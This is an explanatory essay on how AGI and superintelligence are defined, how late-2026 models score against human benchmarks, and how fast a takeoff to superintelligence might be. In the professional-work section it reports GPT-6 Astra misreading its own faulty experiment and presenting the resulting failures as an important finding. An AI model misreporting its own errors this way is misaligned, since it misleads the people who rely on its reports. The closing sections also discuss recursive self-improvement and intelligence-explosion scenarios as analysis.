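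Goldfeder and colleagues instead object that no machine with finite resources could do well at every computable task. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes all problems are weighted equally, whereas their measure weights them unequally. Their measure is also a scale with no threshold, so a machine can receive a score without doing well at every task.

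A simpler remedy is to restrict the tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", although a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make AIXI attractive. Bostrom's definition already has such a limit, in the words "domains of interest". People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but that is no objection to his definition, because nobody wants nearly all the others solved. Someone still has to decide which tasks are of interest, just as someone has to define "utility" for SAI, so human interests would shape even a measure that didn't depend on human performance.

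### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky wanted a term for the AI developments that would matter most to a charitable funder, and most debates about human likeness were irrelevant to that. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he adds a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

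1. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition.
2. It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
3. It is an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

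Karnofsky intended the term "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than superintelligence, AGI or HLMI. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but be useless at most other work. It would be transformative without being an AGI. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be transformative, but not definitely. It might change very little if, for instance, its developers never let anyone use it.

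The approach has precedents. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, was already discussing, in purely economic terms, machines that could replace people in any organisational role. But "transformative", like "human-level", raises a question of degree, and its meaning soon became vague. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some people used it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something far more drastic. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" it had in mind.

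### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor also care mainly about effects, but they doubt that any threshold of ability will produce them suddenly. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly worked and affected the war almost at once. They expect a declaration of AGI to be disputed and to have no immediate consequences for businesses or governments.

Their main reason is that technologies spread slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to reach their full economic effect, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged below 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. They expect people to move into new tasks while machines take over the old ones.

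What a machine can do in the world also depends on what people allow it to do. A system might know enough to outperform a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the job unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor say people shouldn't and won't allow that. Whether a system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" therefore depends partly on laws and organisations, so no laboratory test of the system could establish it.

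The historical record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on economy-wide effects, though price, one of the usual barriers to adoption, is falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Lower prices let many more firms start trying AI, but they don't remove the need to retrain workers or change laws. The record is a weaker guide to effects that need few users. A single laboratory could use AI to design better AI, or to invent one decisive technology, long before most firms had reorganised. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI improving itself, and that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects. They want early warning systems for it, but they point out that a system could be an AGI without being close to improving itself, or could be close to improving itself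 without being an AGI.

Definitions based on effects are weakest at giving early warning, since effects are visible only after the fact. The first item on Karnofsky's list requires a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving a historic transition. Historians might agree on that decades later, so a government that waited for them before writing safety rules would write them after the transition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this limitation. They think people can meaningfully call a system an AGI only in retrospect, and that definitions based on impact don't help anyone anticipate AGI.

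Karnofsky's second item makes the definition useful as a warning, because it concerns what a system *could* do, which people can at least try to test in advance. But it also brings human performance back into the definition, because a system that can do people's jobs at about the same cost matches people.

Toner (2026) recommends dropping the term "AGI" and saying which milestone one expects to matter, and why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could test for this by checking whether its research continues at the same pace without people, and could do so before any effects were noticeable in the rest of the economy.

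## Whether uneven abilities make matching and exceeding the same

Machines are much better at some tasks than at others, and their strengths differ from those of people. By the time a machine's weakest skill reaches human level, its other skills will probably be far past that level. The first AI to match people at every task would therefore exceed them at almost every one, so it might make little practical difference whether a definition of AGI requires matching or exceeding human performance.

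AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, argued that if "human-level AI" means AI at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first such machine may seem "very super-human". Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

### A worked example

The invented scores below cover five families of tasks. The human reference is 100 in each, and the example assumes that a score of 200 means twice as good.

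| Task family | Machine now | After every score doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 | 600 |
| Programming | 200 | 400 |
| Writing | 150 | 300 |
| Managing a project | 90 | 180 |
| Learning on the job | 50 | 100 |
| **Average** | **158** | **316** |

The machine already averages 158 and reaches human level in three of five families. It is therefore an AGI under a rule that uses the average, or one that requires only "most" tasks, as OpenAI's charter does, but not under a rule that requires every task.

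After the doubling, the machine scores exactly 100 in learning and above 100 in the other four tasks. It now meets the matching threshold for every task, and with one more point in learning it would also meet the exceeding threshold, so the two are nearly the same for this machine. They would be further apart for a machine with even abilities. If it scored 100 in everything, it would match people but would have to improve in all five tasks to exceed them.

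The machine is still some way from superintelligence. If "greatly exceeds" means at least twice as good, it qualifies in only three of the five families, which is not "virtually all domains". Learning on the job would reach 200 only after every score doubled again. Bostrom also compares superintelligence with the best human minds, so if 100 represents a typical professional, the machine has even further to go.

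*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how AI could change firms, formally defines these categories. It calls an AI "minimal AGI" if its abilities lie within the range that people cover, including mixtures of different people, and "superintelligent" if its abilities dominate that whole range. A machine that is better than everyone at mathematics but worse than most people at managing a project fits neither definition. As its weak skills improve, it could become superintelligent in the paper's sense without first being a minimal AGI. The paper's standard for superintelligence is lower than Bostrom's because it doesn't require a large lead.

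The example assumes that every score doubles, but developers might work mainly on the weak ones. If they raised only the last two scores to 100, the machine would match people everywhere but exceed them in three families instead of four. It would still be far ahead in mathematics. The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that the first machine to match people everywhere will exceed them at many things, though not necessarily at almost everything.

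Some evidence suggests that models keep much the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Their profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Language, social cognition and factual memory were among the strongest abilities. Planning and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

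A rule that covers every task lets one unimportant task decide the result. AI Impacts gives the example of a few customers who prefer human waiters. A machine that could do everything else would change the world just as much, so AI Impacts considers it too strict to require success in every economically useful skill. It also discusses calling a machine human-level when it is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills, but finds this hard to define because a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a person. Still, it warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies.

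Real benchmarks don't have a scale like the one in the example. If a person answers 90% of the questions correctly and a machine answers 99%, the machine has 1.1 times as many right answers but only a tenth as many wrong ones, and neither ratio measures how many times better the machine is. A test capped at 100% also can't record a score of 300. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts human and AI results from several benchmarks side by side, but warns that readers can compare scores only within a benchmark.

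Such evidence becomes outdated quickly. That chart lists ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, among the tests on which people still outperform AI, with an AI score of 4.9% from a 2025 paper. In July 2026, the month the chart was published, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

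Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. He also promised 400,000 more of the processors that run such models, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

Huang didn't define AGI in his post. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), but he didn't say whether Astra could do that. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

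Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed for a bet about AI progress. They would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks sound more like superintelligence. That seems fair for the three that require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight, so it would have to equal some of the most accomplished people alive in at least one field. But Marcus and Brundage offered eight successes as strong evidence of AGI, not as a requirement, so a system that managed only seven could still be an AGI.

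A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed abilities. The available results were very uneven. The table below combines some of them with scores for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

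| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | unfamiliar games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's setup | the same games | no comparable score | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work at a computer's command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

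These scores don't by themselves show where Astra is above or below human level. Most people would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath Tier 4, so even a score of 20% would be superhuman compared with the median adult. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench could be better or worse than a typical office worker's, but OpenAI's announcement gives no human score to compare it with.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. The human reference for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. In OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the reference on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it thought an AI might need to explore much more than people did, even in games it solved.

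The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model running in different software. In the standard setup, Astra chose what to write in its notes and could carry only those notes from one request to the next. OpenAI's setup also preserved the model's hidden reasoning. This mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

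People played with their memories intact, so OpenAI's setup is arguably closer to the human conditions. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, so the comparison with Sol should use 62.7% rather than 99.9%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

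Astra beat people in actions but not in price. Human participants received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while testing Astra in the standard setup cost $26,098. That would pay people for about 2,000 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so an AGI must match humans at learning every skill. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, and someone who learns a new board game in ten minutes may still need a year to learn to run a restaurant.

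Still, what had looked like a deep weakness disappeared in months, even allowing for differences in test setup. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models in spring 2026. By November, ARC Prize listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These later scores probably come from the more favourable kind of setup, since the same list gives GPT-6 99.95%.

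Other abilities improved less, and some got worse. The Next Web reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than Sol at long pieces of knowledge work but worse at banking support, scientific programming and a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Their overall scores were the same. This is some evidence against the assumption that all abilities improve together.

The unevenness also lasted into the next version. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on an index the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a test of 206 professional tasks but still described it as bad at software engineering (*Evaluating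 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

### Mathematics

AI exceeds people by the widest margin in proving theorems. In October 2026, an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked proof in November.

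According to OpenAI, Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that the gap could be limited to 246, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, in which one term had not changed for more than 80 years.

Many of the best mathematicians had worked on these problems, so solving them is good evidence that a system exceeds the best humans, not just that it matches a typical professional. By analogy with Bostrom's "engineering superintelligence", one could reasonably call such a system a theorem-proving superintelligence. "Mathematical superintelligence" would be a bigger claim, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts for answering them. Proving existing conjectures is weaker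 evidence of those abilities.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations appeared within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society rightly warns against counting the abilities of several systems as those of one, because there may be no single system that has them all.

### Professional work

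Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders marked each piece of work against a list of things they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65%.

Some of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer drew a simple one.

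Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. As in the worked example, the average and the pass mark give very different impressions, because 82% sounds close to human level even though Fable 5.2 never met the employee standard.

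Two features of the test make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Leaving out tasks that AI can already do lowers the pass rate. Managers also send back many human first drafts, so work that falls short of the standard isn't necessarily worse than a typical employee's first attempt.

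A direct comparison with people supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count how often the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared. If evaluators compared two equally good professionals, each should do at least as well as the other about half the time. An AI could therefore match a typical professional without scoring 100%, but 15.8% is still far below half.

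Low scores are harder to interpret without a human comparison. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, the best model scored 12%. The test was designed to be difficult for the best models, so the score shows that they have room to improve, but not that a typical lawyer or chip designer would do better across the same tasks.

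In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it and calls the model "Jagged AGI".

In one of his tests, Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable compared 22 ideas, chose a service to alert equipment sellers to upcoming public projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the work. But he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them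 good value. He thinks AI probably can't yet run a business consistently on its own, so Huang's standard of a $1 billion company is presumably further off.

In another test, Fable rebuilt a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was dull and the second was childish, and Fable detected neither problem until he pointed it out. He can't always tell whether such failures come from bad taste or an unclear request. Many of these failures would be hard to capture in a benchmark because the work was accurate and complete.

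### Which thresholds current systems meet

| Threshold | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General at a basic level ("Emerging AGI") | met | the best models can attempt almost any task set in text |
| Human efficiency in unfamiliar games | met | fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels |
| Better than the best people in one domain | met | proofs of problems that had defeated leading mathematicians |
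| Employee standard at Epoch AI | missed | no passes by six models |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | missed | 15.8% on freelance projects, and much paid work is physical |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | missed | below professionals in many fields |
| Median skilled adult on most tasks ("Competent AGI") | cannot be judged | no agreed list of tasks |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | cannot be judged | depends partly on opinions about prize-winning work |
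| 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues | cannot be judged, probably missed | no scores for the newest models, and GPT-5 got no marks for storing new memories |

Replacing "match" with "exceed", or the reverse, would change none of the first six results. Astra did better than the median player, and the systems that fall short in professional work don't match people, let alone exceed them. The results depend much more on how many tasks a system must pass. Current systems meet the thresholds that concern only breadth or a single kind of task, but miss those that require doing a whole job, or most jobs, to a professional standard.

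"Competent AGI" is the most important unsettled case because it is the best-known matching threshold with a stated human reference. Mollick's verdict suggests that the best models are near it for work on a computer, but the freelance results suggest they are not. The two sets of tasks differ, and the freelance figure is for an older model. Testers would have to agree on a representative list of tasks before anyone could say which impression is right.

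### Whether some weak spots are prerequisites

If general ability depends on a particular skill, a system without that skill may not be general at all, however well it scores on others. The usual example is learning on the job. A new employee may be slow at first, but after six months knows which clients pay late and how the manager likes reports. A model that starts each task with only a file of notes might outperform the employee on the first day but do worse by the end of the year.

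Goldfeder and colleagues give learning this special status, judging a system mainly by how fast it learns. Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI before companies adopted it, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, yet would learn and reason much better. This standard requires a machine to far exceed human learning, so one that learned exactly as well as a person would fail it.

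Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues more generally that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory, so an ordinary average gives a system too much credit for its strengths. He replaces it with a family of averages:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of abilities, and each *s* is a score from 0 to 100. The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and in the extreme case the result is the lowest score. At *p* = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root.

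Because no score can exceed 100, the imaginary machine's results become 100, 100, 100, 90 and 50. Its overall score is 88 when *p* is 1, about 85 when *p* is 0, about 82 when *p* is −1, and 50 in the extreme case. The cap makes more difference than the exponent. Without it, the machine would score 158, 132 and 108 for the same three values of *p*, so its mathematics score would hide its poor learning even at −1, the strictest of the three.

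Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. With the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, this lowers GPT-5's overall score from 58% to 24%. Most of the drop comes from one score, a zero for storing new memories. A zero would make the geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the overall score would have been about 36%, still well below 58%. The unevenness therefore matters, but the exact figure of 24% means little.

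The evidence that abilities depend on one another comes mainly from people, and GPT-5's scores don't follow the human pattern. So no general rule prevents a machine from being superhuman at one thing and very bad at another. But most jobs combine several abilities over weeks or months, and a single weakness can spoil the result.

The ARC-AGI-3 results illustrate both points. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software preserved more of the model's earlier reasoning, so poor memory had been holding back its overall performance. But engineers removed much of the problem without changing the model. OpenAI has also introduced what Hendrycks and colleagues would call a workaround, an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes during long programming projects and search its earlier work.

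But better memory may not be enough. Astra misread its own faulty experiment, and Fable failed to notice that its literature course was dull. Neither mistake seems to come from forgetting. If they can't judge their own work well, more notes might help only after someone else points out a mistake.

The reply about prerequisites is therefore a good reason not to rely on "most tasks" alone. A definition could require human-level learning and judgement, plus most other skills. The imaginary machine would fail that test now because it scores 50 for learning, despite its average of 158.

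But this reply also strengthens the argument from unevenness. If poor learning holds back a machine's other abilities, fixing it should improve them all. A machine that could learn a job as well as a person would also bring its speed and existing knowledge to that job. It would probably exceed people by an even wider margin than in the worked example, where learning was one score among five. Even then, it would only match people at learning itself, and Bostrom's definition would still require it to far surpass the best human minds in nearly every other field where it had only matched them.

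## How large the step from human level to superintelligence is

If superintelligence followed the first human-level machine within a few months, it would hardly matter which one people called AGI. A government that waited for AGI before writing safety rules would have very little time under either definition. If the step took thirty years, the choice of definition would matter more, because a generation would live with machines that matched people without far surpassing them.

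People who disagree about how large the step is often have different levels of intelligence in mind. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to far outperform the best human minds. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites two much higher levels in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. One, from a pair of researchers, is a machine at least 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. The other, considered by the philosopher David Chalmers, is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine could fall well short of both levels and still meet Bostrom's definition.

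### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom models the takeoff with a single equation, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for the online reading group on his book:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes.

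Suppose that, on an invented scale, a human-level machine is at level 1 and a superintelligence is at level 10, and that the machine at first gains one level a year.

| Effort | Difficulty | Levels gained per year at level 5 | Years from level 1 to level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 1 | 9 |
| rises in step with intelligence | constant | 5 | 2.3 |
| rises in step with intelligence | falls in proportion | 25 | 0.9 |
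| rises in step with intelligence | rises just as fast | 1 | 9 |

The last row has the same result as the first because a machine ten times as good at research makes no faster progress on problems that are ten times as hard. In the third row, growth speeds up so much that the machine would pass every finite level within a year. According to Thorstad, in Bostrom's own example of this case the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and the curve becomes infinite at 18 months.

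Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one. All four times in the table would count as moderate.

Effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence only if the machine supplies most of the effort, which is why crossover matters so much in Bostrom's account. Grace illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time. Google then makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, cooked for them and drove them to work, a 10% improvement in everything might make them nearly 10% more productive, and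 the feedback would start to be noticeable.

### Grace's reconstruction of the argument

Grace breaks Bostrom's case for a fairly quick takeoff into ten steps:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. People will put more effort into AI research at that point.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay high for a while before crossover.
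5. Either this high ratio will produce explosive growth, or crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will rise ever faster as the AI's own abilities grow.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. AI at crossover will therefore reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

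Steps 4, 5 and 8 are assumptions that the argument seems to need but that Bostrom doesn't state in the chapter. Grace doesn't think the argument holds, and considers step 5 the most controversial. Investors often put a lot of money into a promising technology, but the project rarely grows until it contributes more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. More money may not speed up progress much, either. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress. This is only one example, but Grace chose it before seeing the results.

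Step 5 is more plausible now than in 2014, because AI companies have begun to use their own models for research. AI differs from renewable energy in this respect, since a better solar panel does little to help engineers design the next one. But crossover requires the AI to do most of the improving, so using AI for some of the research is not enough.

Step 2 has held up less well. In support of it, Bostrom argued that a new human-level machine could quickly improve by reading everything people have written, and that its owners could buy it much more hardware. A commenter on Grace's post objected that developers would have exploited such easy gains on the way to human level. This is largely what happened with language models, which were trained on much of the internet and run on enormous amounts of hardware before there was agreement that they matched people. Bostrom also suggested that a single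 missing insight might suddenly make everything else work. That remains possible, but as the commenter noted, one could say the same of any research project.

### Whether rapid growth can last

Thorstad's main target is the assumption in step 8. He gives five reasons to doubt that a machine's intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate:

- such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence;
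- good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones;
- a single slow component can hold back the whole process;
- energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits;
- performance has risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Drug research is one of his examples of ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, that number had fallen to less than one.

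He also warns against assuming that past growth will continue. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve of accelerating growth to the world's population and got an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. AI could level off too, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh shows in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that this could happen even if a machine improves itself forever. If a machine at level 1 gains half a level, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it keeps improving but never reaches level 2.

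Thorstad's most specific criticism concerns the third row of the table, where difficulty falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supported that case by assuming that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Even with that correction, recalcitrance fell steeply for transistors, because Bostrom's equation defines it as effort per unit. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, the last doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the first. So although the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

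Thorstad's other point about Moore's law, that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to the number of transistors, is much stronger. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains.

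But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Bostrom's equation requires a unit of intelligence, which nobody has, so neither he nor Thorstad can use these records to establish how difficulty changes as a machine gets smarter.

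Some economists avoid the problem by modelling efficiency instead, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out a version for AI that does research as well as a person:

$$\dot{A} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

- *A* is the AI's efficiency, and *A* with a dot is how fast it rises.
- *C* is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and *δ* (delta) is their productivity.
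- *λ* (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If it is 1, twice as many make twice the progress, but at 0.5 it takes four times as many.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the supply of AI research grows faster than its difficulty, and progress accelerates towards infinity. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, growth is slower than exponential. The table below gives some results for *λ* = 0.7, with computing power held constant and efficiency initially rising by 100% a year.

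| *β* | Years to become 10 times as efficient | Years to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 23 |

Diminishing returns and bottlenecks make an enormous difference to the thousandfold gain but fairly little to the tenfold one. If AI could do nine-tenths of a research programme instantly, but the rest still took as long as before, the programme would run at most ten times as fast. That would rule out an explosion within days, but ten years of progress could still take only one. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore gives much stronger reason to doubt that machines will become thousands of times as intelligent as people than to think that Bostrom's threshold is far away.

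In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make a related distinction between a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning.

Forethought adds a constraint that most equations of this kind leave out, which is the time it takes to use one AI to build the next. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes six months, the fourth one passes level 10 after two years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the fourth arrives in just over 11 months, and infinitely many would fit into a year. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per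 generation shrinks towards zero. Training and testing a large model takes time, so real growth would have to slow at some point. But Forethought notes that an accelerating curve could still describe progress accurately over a large range of abilities before then.

### What a human-level machine could do with more computers

Genewein and colleagues describe six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. Digital minds can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in memory. They can also move to a better computer, make exact copies of themselves with their memories intact, and share what they learn directly with other copies. All six advantages grow with computing power, and people can't extend their brains in the same way.

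Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly *effective compute* is growing, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need only about a third as much computing for the same result. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that could run 1,000 human-level AIs could run a million of them three years later.

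Errors in the three factors compound as well. If each were 20% lower, total growth would be under sixfold a year, or about 40 million-fold over a decade instead of 10 billion-fold. Genewein and colleagues also stress that nobody knows how effective compute translates into ability. Ten times as much compute might make a machine ten times as capable, or it might only add as much ability as the previous tenfold increase did.

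They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once:

1. *Scaling*: larger models, with more data and computing power.
2. *New methods*: a design that differs sharply from today's large pretrained networks.
3. *Groups*: many AGIs that work together, as people do in companies and markets.
4. *Recursive improvement*: AI that speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.

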